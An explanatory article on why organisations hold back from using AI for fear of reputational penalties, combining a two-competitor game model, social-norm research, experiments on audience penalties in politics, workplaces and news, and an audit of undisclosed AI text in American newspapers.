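# Reputational caution about AI under competition

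## How reputational restraint works and when competition breaks it

Reputational restraint means not using or supplying artificial intelligence (AI) for some purpose because of what voters, readers, customers, job applicants or staff would think. A political campaign might refuse to run AI-generated images of its opponent even though they are legal. A newspaper might decline to publish AI-written articles, and an AI company might withhold a finished product. Whoever holds back is called the abstainer, and a competitor that goes ahead is called the adopter.

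The abstainer fears the AI penalty, which is the measured fall in trust, approval or willingness to deal with someone when people learn that they used AI. The penalty affects only those whose use is discovered, so its force depends on the chance of discovery, the probability that the relevant audience finds out. An adopter that escapes notice keeps any advantage AI gives it in speed, cost or reach, and the abstainer has to compete without that advantage. This sometimes makes careful organisations shrink or give in, but whether it does depends on what the adopter gains and how its audience reacts.

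### Reputation, law, quality and conviction

Organisations also avoid AI for reasons that have little to do with reputation. A law may forbid the use, the output may be too poor to sell, or the people in charge may think the use is wrong regardless of what others think. From outside, the conduct looks the same whatever the reason.

One way to tell reputational restraint from other kinds is to ask what an organisation would do if nobody could find out. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes two people, Anan and Dayo, who both say that a wife should not commit adultery. Anan believes that adultery always comes out in the end and that it is wise to avoid the punishment. Dayo believes that it is a breach of trust, whatever the consequences. If adultery became impossible to detect, Anan could easily change her mind, but Dayo would not. By the same reasoning, an organisation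 that would use AI if its audience could never find out is protecting its reputation. One that would still refuse either objects on principle or finds that the tool does not work well enough. Legal restraint needs a separate check, which is whether the use was lawful to begin with, because people may also be tempted to break the law when nobody can find out.

The reputational penalty for using AI is easy to confuse with the penalty for bad work. A publisher that sells a clumsy machine translation may lose readers who never suspect a machine, because the translation is bad. The AI penalty is a reaction to the use of AI itself, so it can fall on good work too.

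Few organisations face the secrecy question in isolation, but Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested something close to it on individual workers. Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They earned $10, and the best performers, as judged by a human-resources evaluator, could win a repeat job at double the pay. The evaluator saw only how accurate some workers had been, but for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. Workers were assigned to the two groups at random, so the tool, the law and their own convictions could not explain a difference between the groups.

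When their reliance on the AI was visible, workers switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was private. Visibility also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. To avoid looking dependent on a machine, they gave up correct answers and a better chance of the next job, even though Almog had told them that the evaluator was instructed to judge expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. The effect persisted when the evaluator was assured of the workers' good track record and the workers were told so. The fear had some basis. When Almog later had workers rate one another, they marked down heavy users of the AI, although their own pay depended only on how accurate their eventual partner was.

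The participants were freelancers competing for a $20 job, and a company with a brand and several audiences may behave differently. Almog thinks the experiment understates the effect in ordinary workplaces, where nobody spells out the criteria so plainly. The experiment does establish that reputational restraint exists apart from the other motives and that it can leave the person who practises it worse off.

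### Restraint norms and conditional compliance

Fear of how an audience will react can hold back an organisation regardless of what its competitors do. In many fields, members also expect one another to abstain, and think less of those who don't. This shared expectation is a restraint norm.

Bicchieri's (2006) definition of social norms, in *The Rules We Live By*, fits the case closely. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people will comply only if they also believe that those who expect them to comply might punish them if they don't.

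Suppose the book publishers in some country share a rule against AI-generated covers. A publisher has a reason to keep paying illustrators if it believes that its competitors still do and would despise it for stopping. If it comes to believe that the others have quietly stopped, that reason weakens, even though its opinion of illustrators hasn't changed. This is conditional compliance, which means following a norm only as long as enough others appear to follow it. It distinguishes social norms from moral rules, which in principle apply whatever others do. Social norms also differ from laws because their sanctions are informal (gossip, censure, ostracism).

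The relevant "others" are what Bicchieri calls the reference network, the people whose conduct and approval matter to a particular decision. For a restraint norm, these are mostly competitors and professional peers. But customers are often the ones who impose the AI penalty, and they may not agree with the reference network. Publishers might keep disapproving of generated covers long after readers have stopped caring, or the reverse.

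Much AI use is invisible from outside, which affects how a norm of restraint decays. Bicchieri hypothesizes that norms about private behaviour may last longer than other norms, because nobody observes compliance directly, and may then decay very quickly once it becomes public how widely they are broken. Half the publishers in the example could be generating covers while each believed that the rest abstained, and the norm would look healthy until someone published a count.

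*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested how much compliance depends on what others do, using a deliberately pointless rule. Participants moved a circle across a screen and lost money for every second they took. The rule was to wait at a red light, and breaking it hurt nobody. In one part of the study, 159 people said what they would do at different levels of compliance by others. About 20% would obey however few others did, 34% would never obey, and 31% would obey only once enough others did. The rest showed no steady pattern. So Bicchieri's conditional followers are a large minority, at least in this setting, and some people who follow a norm will keep following it even if a competitor defects.

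In a further experiment, participants watched the recorded moves of earlier players before choosing. With no one to watch, 77% obeyed the rule. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered this by about eight percentage points, and when all six players broke the rule, 55% still obeyed. Participants who saw violations also judged them less inappropriate, but did not judge obedience any less appropriate. Both effects matter for norm erosion, which is a lasting fall in compliance with a norm or in disapproval of breaking it. There was some sign that the effect lasted, since people who had watched others break the rule broke it more often when they were alone again.

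Good examples influenced people much less than bad ones. In *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* (Molleman, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), 750 Americans chose how far to follow a costly rule, on a scale from 0 for full obedience to 1 for complete violation. Seeing someone obey moved their next choice 0.013 towards obedience, while seeing a major violation moved it 0.148 towards violation. An earlier experiment on charitable giving, reported in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022), found the same imbalance. Donations were about 20% lower when participants could see one another's choices, because they copied the takers and ignored the givers.

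The two studies found different effects of social closeness. In the charity experiment, a small sign of common ground (whether others had answered a baseball question correctly) led people to copy good conduct too, and the decline stopped. Molleman and colleagues, who used political party as the sign of closeness, found that major violations by socially close people had more influence. These results don't justify assuming that a tight-knit trade protects its norms better than a loose one. All of these experiments also tested individuals on artificial tasks, whereas an organisation decides more slowly, involves more people and has a competitor.

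### A model with two competitors

A small model can illustrate the effect of a rival. Two competitors each choose whether to adopt AI for some disputed purpose, and four quantities determine the outcome for each. The numbers are arbitrary and don't describe any actual field.

- The gain from AI is 3 for a competitor that adopts alone. If both adopt, the gains cancel and neither is ahead.
- The loss to the abstainer is 3 when only its rival adopts.
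- The chance of discovery varies from case to case.
- The penalty if discovered is 10 for a lone adopter, but only 5 each when both use AI.

If both abstain, each gets 0. Otherwise, the expected result is the gain or loss from competition minus the penalty times the chance of discovery.

| Expected result | 20% chance of discovery | 40% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each, if both abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
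| Lone adopter | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Lone abstainer | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Each, if both adopt | −1 | −2 | −3.5 |

In the 40% case, a competitor thinking of moving first can expect 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it has now, so it abstains. But once its rival has adopted, for whatever reason, abstaining yields −3 and following yields −2, so it follows. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to abstain if the other abstains and to adopt if the other adopts. Mutual restraint and mutual adoption are both stable, but mutual adoption leaves both sides worse off.

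If the chance of discovery falls to 20%, moving first yields 3 − 2 = +1, so each competitor adopts unprompted. Each would also adopt if its rival already had, since −1 is better than −3. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up at −1 when joint restraint would have given them 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the condition as an ordering of four payoffs, T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone, the reward for joint restraint, the punishment for joint defection and the "sucker" payoff for being restrained alone. Here they are 1, 0, −1 and −3. The economist Amartya Sen discussed a many-person version of the dilemma alongside the assurance problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967).

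With these numbers, moving first is worthwhile when ten times the chance of discovery is less than 3, which means a chance below 30%. Following is worthwhile when five times the chance of discovery is less than 3, which means a chance below 60%. Between 30% and 60%, the competitors are in the assurance game. Above 60%, a competitor does better to abstain even if its rival adopts, as the 70% column shows, so competition does not break restraint.

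Restraint fails for different reasons in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a competitor needs to know only its own payoffs to defect, whereas in the assurance game its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the rival's adopting. At a 40% chance of discovery, abstaining is worth −3*q* on average and adopting is worth −1 − *q*, so adopting becomes the better choice once *q* passes one half. Enough suspicion can therefore end restraint even if nobody has adopted yet.

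Bicchieri reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Rules We Live By*. A norm turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, because people who expect others to cooperate, and believe that others expect it of them, come to prefer cooperating with cooperators. The new game again has two equilibria, one of which is better for everyone. A player who then sees the other side defect becomes less confident that it is following the norm, and may go back to playing the original dilemma. In her account the norm works by changing players' preferences, rather than through the penalty used in the model above. A real restraint norm probably works through both preferences and penalties.

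The most questionable number in the model is the 5, the penalty for each competitor when both adopt. If the penalty stayed at 10, a 40% chance of discovery would make the expected penalty for following 4, more than the 3 lost by staying out, and the abstainer would keep abstaining. The assurance game therefore depends on the penalty shrinking when adoption spreads. There is some reason to expect this, because a customer who dislikes AI has nowhere else to go once both competitors use it, and Gächter and colleagues found that violations look less inappropriate after people have seen some. Looser support comes from *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022), which found that people assign less punishment to someone who causes a death together with others than to someone who does so alone. But rivals who adopt separately are not acting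 together, and the effect was much weaker for offences without a victim, which many disputed uses of AI would resemble. The actual size of the penalty, for one adopter or for many, would have to be measured.

There is better experimental evidence that the chance of discovery matters, though a small chance seems to add very little. When Gächter and colleagues attached a 10% risk of losing all earnings to breaking their traffic-light rule, 62% of participants obeyed, about the same as with no punishment. At a 90% risk, 78% obeyed.

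The examples so far have assumed identical competitors, but real competitors seldom are. Suppose the chance of discovery is still 40%, but one competitor is a newcomer with less reputation to lose, so its penalty for adopting alone is 5. Its expected penalty is then 2, and it adopts because adopting alone earns it 3 − 2 = +1. Its established rival faces the original penalties, but also earns 1.5 for being known to abstain, perhaps from customers who want a supplier that doesn't use AI. The rival gets −2 if it follows and −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 if it stays out, so it stays out, and neither competitor can do better by switching.

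Contrary to the usual story, the rival's adoption has produced no imitation. The adopter has gained and the abstainer has lost ground, but abstaining was still the better of the abstainer's remaining choices. Other adherents can therefore keep to a norm after one abandons it.

### What a case has to show

Many cautious organisations do badly, and many of their rivals use AI, so a case counts as caution losing only if the evidence establishes three things.

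Reputation must have been the reason for holding back. Public statements are weak evidence of this, because an organisation may cite principle or responsibility when it actually feared its customers' reaction or had software that did not work. Internal documents are better evidence, as is conduct that changes with visibility, which occurred among Almog's freelancers. An organisation that avoids AI only where customers can see it is unlikely to be acting from conviction.

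The abstainer must also have lost votes, sales, applicants, contracts or whatever else it is competing for, compared with what it would have had if the rival had abstained too. If adopting AI only saves the rival money, the abstainer loses nothing until the saving leads to lower prices, better work or wider reach.

Finally, the rival's use of AI must have caused the loss. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri explains that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, provided nothing else was sufficient to bring it about. Suppose a publisher that still pays illustrators loses a tenth of its sales in the year its competitor switches to AI-generated covers. If the competitor also signed a best-selling author that year, the covers may not have contributed to the loss.

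## How much audiences penalise the use of AI

The two-competitor model used invented penalties, but researchers have measured real ones in experiments. Most show people the same work or message and tell a random half that AI had a part in it. They often report the result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. When *d* is 0.37, there is about a 60% chance that a randomly chosen person who was told about the AI gives a harsher rating than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. If AI made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

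### Political campaigns

Voters may object to an AI campaigner because it is a machine, or because it is trying to change their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, separated the two reactions. In February and March 2026 they surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about outreach by a campaign that took a different position on it. The study randomly varied whether the contact was a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants judged the description without talking to a campaigner or a chatbot.

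The table shows how many points each feature moved the average answer on a seven-point scale. Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | AI, US | AI, UK | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
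| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.18 (n.s.) | −0.23 |

People saw persuasion mainly as a threat to their freedom, with a *d* of 0.53 in the US and 0.51 in the UK, against 0.11 and 0.17 for AI. Their objection to AI was more about propriety. On the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate", the AI effect was 0.37 in the US and 0.36 in the UK, against 0.21 and 0.28 for persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not plan this last comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the results in the table, but it suggests that many voters have a view of how campaigns should behave, separate from any annoyance at the message.

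The researchers had predicted that a persuasive chatbot would draw a larger penalty than the two separate penalties added together. In the US the penalties roughly added up, and in the UK the combined penalty was smaller than their sum on four of the six measures. A campaign therefore loses the most goodwill by using AI when its outreach is otherwise harmless, such as giving out information. Every campaign in the experiment took a position the participant disagreed with, so the penalty for a friendly campaign could be smaller.

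Audiences also object more to deceptive uses of AI than to routine ones, but many object to both. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke asked 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about fifteen ways in which campaigns use AI. About 68% thought that using a deepfake (realistic fabricated video or audio) to attack an opponent violated campaign norms, while 58% said the same of using AI to optimise advertisements, 55% of using it for writing, and 48% of using it to decide where to spend resources.

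The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, the trade body for US campaign professionals, made two versions of a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate. Both used the same script, but one contained no AI-generated material and the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval fell sharply when the notice appeared, even on the advertisement that contained no AI. Viewers also paid closer attention after it appeared. The notice measurably lowered trust when it was in large type, but many viewers missed it in small type.

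Part of this penalty must therefore come from the label, and the word "manipulated" is close to an accusation. Campaigns & Elections doesn't report how many viewers there were or how large the fall was, and the consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimer laws do harm. The direction of the result is credible, because researchers without that interest found the same. In 2024, New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed political advertisements to about 1,000 people and found that AI disclaimers made the candidates seem less trustworthy and less appealing (Engadget, *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*). *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a more recent experiment by Dempsey in which disclosure made candidates seem less authentic and less trustworthy.

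The penalty also differs by party. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll by Siena University and the New York Times in which 42% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans called AI mostly bad. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the AI penalty in the US was larger the further left the respondent stood, though respondents across the spectrum penalised AI. In the UK, political orientation instead affected how respondents reacted to persuasion. American parties may therefore resemble the unequal competitors in the model, where one side adopts AI because it has less to lose and the other does better by not adopting it.

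### Colleagues, clients and employers

The largest set of workplace experiments is Schilke and Reimann's (2025), with thirteen experiments and more than 5,000 participants in total. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she graded with AI, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertising disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that the AI only proofread or that a human had reviewed its output, did not remove the effect. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attributes the loss of trust to a sense that the discloser has departed from the expectation that people do such work themselves.

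In the experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. But a user who expects to escape notice still has a reason to say nothing. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, for example, staying quiet loses less trust on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. More generally, this holds whenever the chance of discovery is lower than the trust lost through disclosure divided by the trust lost through exposure.

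In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied judgements of character rather than trust. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, people who used AI at work expected others to doubt their competence and motivation, and others did doubt them. Their earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), compared AI with other sources of help. Employees who got help from AI seemed lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got help elsewhere or none, so the penalty is not simply for needing help.

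This penalty can disappear or even reverse, depending on the task. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, evaluators in the same research programme rated AI users as slightly better candidates than non-users when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises a similar finding by Claessens, Veitch and Everett. People judged AI use harshly in tasks that maintain relationships, where it suggested that the user did not care, and much less harshly in coding or scheduling.

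Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 participants a written message and varied whether its author was a person, an AI or a person with AI assistance. Participants penalised both the AI-written message and the AI-assisted one. This experiment and Schilke and Reimann's give firms little reason to expect that they will escape the penalty because AI only helped their staff.

### Labels on news

Readers also penalise news that carries an AI label. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true. One of those studies attributed this to readers assuming that no human had supervised the AI. In another, readers trusted labelled articles less even though they considered them accurate and fair. Listing the article's sources reduced this effect.

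Prajod and colleagues tested how much a publisher should say about its use of AI. They recruited 40 people around a research institute and excluded six who had overlooked a disclosure, leaving 34 for analysis. Everyone read four of a fictional outlet's AI-assisted articles that carried no disclosure. On two further sets of articles, one group saw a single line about AI and the other saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, stated that humans had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors.

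After each set, participants chose whether they would subscribe to the outlet. They said yes in 17 of 34 cases (50%) with no disclosure, 14 of 32 (44%) with the one-line disclosure, and 10 of 36 (28%) with the detailed paragraph. Scores on a trust questionnaire fell only with the paragraph, and only for lifestyle articles. Of the 34 participants, 22 said they preferred the paragraph, but a publisher that followed this preference would have lost subscribers.

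These numbers are small. The overall fall in subscriptions in the paragraph group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), though it was significant for articles that AI had mostly written (p = 0.046). Participants also always read the undisclosed set first, so some may just have tired of the outlet. That can't be the whole explanation, because the single-line group read the articles in the same order and changed their minds much less.

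The reason a publisher gives for using AI somewhat affects how readers respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labelling in social media, describes an experiment by Li and Lu with AI-generated news images. Readers responded better when the outlet said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money, but even with the privacy explanation they trusted the outlet less than if it had used photographs.

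In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), participants read an article about universal basic income, with or without a line stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The survey asked about the article's accuracy, as well as interest in the policy and support for it. The label lowered confidence in the article's accuracy but had limited other effects.

### From disapproval to lost votes, sales and jobs

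An organisation that avoids AI is safe from a rival that uses it only if the audience acts on its disapproval. The evidence that voters do so is weak. In a June 2024 study of 1,985 Americans, Jungherr and colleagues told some participants about campaigns' deceptive uses of AI, and others about its use in outreach or internal operations. Those who read about deception were more worried and saw a more serious breach of norms, but they did not think less of the parties.

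A follow-up study told 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and Independents which party's candidates were responsible for the deception. Democrats and Republicans both recognised a violation by their own side, but neither group lowered its rating of its own party. Independents did not lower their ratings either, so loyalty alone may not explain the result. Equivalence tests ruled out any substantial change in all three groups.

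The advertising experiments measured trust in a candidate or an advertisement, whereas Jungherr and colleagues measured favourability towards a whole party, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A deceptive advertisement could hurt the candidate who runs it without hurting the party. None of these experiments measured how people actually voted, and people who trust a candidate less may still prefer that candidate to the alternative.

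The advertisement may also work despite the penalty. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that viewers who know a clip is synthetic may still feel negative emotions about the person in it. Viewers who don't know seem to find a fabricated video as persuasive as a real one. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reported that Utah Valley University researchers showed 632 Americans real or deepfake videos about a fictional ballot initiative, and the deepfakes shifted opinion just as much. A campaign would also want to know whether the attack hurt the opponent more than the label hurt the attacker, and an experiment that measures only lost trust can't show this.

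Some of the anger at deceptive uses of AI is directed at AI in general. In the June 2024 experiment, 38% of people who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who read nothing about AI in campaigns. The party that deceives may lose nothing while the public becomes more hostile to AI, including to developers and users who had no part in the deception.

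Willingness to take part in outreach did not fall in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey either, despite the bad ratings. They suggest that people were already so reluctant to talk to the other side that their willingness could hardly fall further. A campaign that tracked only its response rate would not notice that it was losing goodwill.

The experiment by Prajod and colleagues suggests that using AI loses an outlet subscriptions, but the choice involved no money and the outlet was fictional. The evidence of a penalty is stronger for hiring. Reif and colleagues gave participants a material incentive to choose the candidate they thought best, and those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. Almog's freelancers had similarly rated heavy AI users lower, even though doing so could have disadvantaged them. These two experiments concern the choice of workers, and none of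 the three tested whether applicants avoid employers that use AI.

People probably act on their disapproval of AI most readily when they lose little by doing so. An employer with two similar candidates, or a reader who has no subscription yet, can easily avoid AI. But a committed Democrat or Republican would have to help the other party in order to punish their own for using it.

### Whether the penalty shrinks as use spreads

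The assurance game in the model depends on the penalty for using AI shrinking once both competitors adopt it. The best support for this comes from *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,026 software engineers at a large technology company reviewed identical code. Reviewers who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was more severe for women and older workers. Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (*d* = −0.46, compared with −0.02 among adopters).

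Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*) ran a similar test at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Among the participants, 97.8% used AI to generate code. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code with randomly varied labels. The effect of an AI label on ratings of the author's competence was small (*d* = −0.07) and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample was large enough to give a more than 99% chance of detecting a penalty of the earlier size. The engineers did give lower ratings to code labelled with a junior author's title, so they were not ignoring labels altogether.

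The two results are consistent. At the first company, 41% of engineers had adopted AI. The average of the two groups' effects, weighted by their shares, is about −0.28, close to the −0.31 that Acar and colleagues measured overall. With 97.8% adopters, the average would be −0.03. The penalty could therefore almost disappear without anyone changing how they react to AI, because nearly all the judges would be users. This assumes that late adopters react like early ones, but people who adopt a tool only because their employer insists may still think less of others who use it.

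The Microsoft result has weaknesses too. The disclosure was in a short note accompanying the code, and Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant noticed it. Some clearly did, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, and its engineers may be unusually comfortable with them.

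Widespread use of AI does not always remove the penalty. The software company Atlassian surveyed US knowledge workers, 94% of whom used AI at work, and ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 of them. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Ober quotes Reimann as saying that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. In a pooled analysis of their experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was weaker, but still present, among evaluators who viewed technology favourably.

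The type of work is a more likely explanation for the difference than openness about AI, because about three quarters of Atlassian's respondents also talked about their use with managers and peers. Code is technical, reviewers can inspect it directly, and AI has become a standard tool for writing it. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard, using it reveals less about a person. That should happen sooner for code than for work in which people see AI use as a sign of laziness or indifference.

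There is no comparable sign that the penalty has declined in politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found it on five of six measures in both countries in early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Their questions differed from those in the 2024 surveys, so the results can't be compared to tell whether the penalty grew or shrank in between. People who considered AI risky imposed a larger penalty, and respondents in both countries rated that risk above 5 out of 7 on average.

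## Hidden use in journalism

News publishers have good reason to expect a penalty for using AI, but readers seldom notice unless someone points it out. In a nine-country survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, only 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% with AI-made news that had some human oversight (Abu-Fadel, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, 2026). Surveys by Trusting News found that 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose AI use, but 42% were less likely to trust a story after seeing a disclosure (WYSO, *People want journalists to say when they use AI*, 2026).

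An outlet that expects readers to distrust AI text can avoid this penalty and keep the savings by publishing the text without a label. In University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, the computer scientist Mohit Iyyer says that readers generally cannot know whether a human or an AI wrote the news they are reading. An outlet that labels its AI articles keeps the savings but incurs the penalty, while one that doesn't use AI forgoes the savings, and its readers may see no difference between its work and a rival's.

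Hiding AI use loses less trust on average than disclosing it, as long as discovery is unlikely enough. If the chance of discovery is 5%, disclosure is the better choice only when exposure would lose more than twenty times as much trust as disclosure. This calculation fits a single article better than a whole newspaper. Suppose each AI-written article has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure. The writer of one article can almost ignore the risk, but an outlet that publishes a thousand of them has about a 63% chance of at least one exposure, if the chances are independent. A contributor may therefore hide AI use that the publisher would much rather forbid.

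Publishers can also make discovery less likely through their choice of tools. For the Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, Djordje Padejski catalogued 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. In-house tools generally made newsrooms more efficient with little or no public exposure, while AI summaries and chatbots for readers were far more prone to errors and reputational damage. The catalogue includes only projects that newsrooms made public, so it cannot measure what they hide.

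### The audit of American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. The articles came from 1,528 American newspapers, which published them online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, or 9.1% in total. A mixed label means that some passages look human-written and others look AI-generated. It does not show whether AI drafted the article or only reworked parts of it.

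The researchers then examined 200 articles that Pangram had flagged, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI. Only 7 (3.5%) disclosed its use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 had one that allowed AI, and 2 had one that prohibited it.

Publishers' fear of the penalty would explain so much silence, but there are other possible explanations. Some journalists may think AI editing is no more worth mentioning than a spell-checker. Most of these newspapers showed no public sign of having a disclosure rule, and an editor may not know how a reporter produced a draft. Russell and colleagues draw no conclusions about anyone's intent. Almog's experiment is better evidence that people change how they use AI when others can see it, but it studied freelancers sorting images.

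AI use was much more common at smaller newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. Rates varied even more by owner, from above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media to under 1% at Nash Holdings and Hearst. Russell and colleagues note that some owners see AI as a reputational risk, while others emphasise savings. This fits the version of the two-competitor model in which the side with less reputation to lose adopts first. But small papers also have fewer staff, and the audit can't show whether they use AI more because they worry less about exposure or because they have a greater need for cheap copy.

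In the summer of 2025, the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* for AI use. Most writers of flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. Veteran columnists had almost no flagged pieces. Guest writers don't have to keep working at the newspaper after hiding AI use, but they risk its reputation as well as their own.

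AI text can also enter a newspaper without anyone in the newsroom using AI. Russell and colleagues found an AI-generated quotation, probably supplied by a source, in an otherwise human-written article in the *Calexico Chronicle*. Press releases could be a larger route. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of June releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI text by Pangram's own count. That was about twice the share a year earlier. A newspaper that avoids AI but copies from these releases will publish some of that text.

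The audit's figures describe the summer of 2025. In a notice dated 12 June 2026 in AI News Audit's *Updates*, the researchers said they had added articles up to that date and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, but the notice gives no new overall share. The share may well be higher now, because more journalists use AI. In a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists by Cision, a public-relations company, about a fifth said they did not use AI, down from a third the year before (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*). Many of the rest may only use it to transcribe interviews.

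### How reliable the detector is

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written articles that it wrongly flags. Pangram estimates its rate for news at about 0.001%, while Jabarian and Imas, whom Russell and colleagues cite, measured 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have been using ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles in the main sample, or 1%, would be false alarms, which is too few to explain the headline figure.

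False positives matter much more at newspapers that hardly use AI. If Pangram wrongly flags 0.10% of human-written articles, and flags 0.71% of news articles at the three national papers, then about one in seven flags at those papers is a mistake. So the less a newsroom uses AI, the larger the share of accusations against it that will be false.

Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labeled human, but to only 78.4% of those it labeled AI-generated. The researchers think the two tools treat mixed human and AI text differently. If they had used GPTZero throughout and these rates had held, the overall share of articles labeled AI-generated would have been about 8.6%, because the two kinds of disagreement partly cancel out.

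It is harder to know how much AI text both tools miss. When the researchers machine-translated articles into other languages, Pangram's AI scores fell by 13% on average, so some rewriting probably hides AI text. The audit also has a conflict of interest because two of its authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, wrote the technical report on Pangram. The check on old articles is reassuring because anyone with the archive and the software could repeat it.

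### Exposure and its cost

In January 2023 the news site Futurism reported that CNET, a technology publication, had been using AI to write financial explainers under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers learned about the AI only if they clicked on the byline. CNET paused the programme and eventually corrected 41 of the 77 articles. That November, Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had run product reviews under the names and AI-generated portraits of writers who did not exist. Its publisher, the Arena Group, blamed a contractor and ended their partnership, while the contractor said humans had written the reviews. Arena dismissed its chief executive two weeks after the report, but the company was also in financial trouble, so the scandal may not have been the reason.

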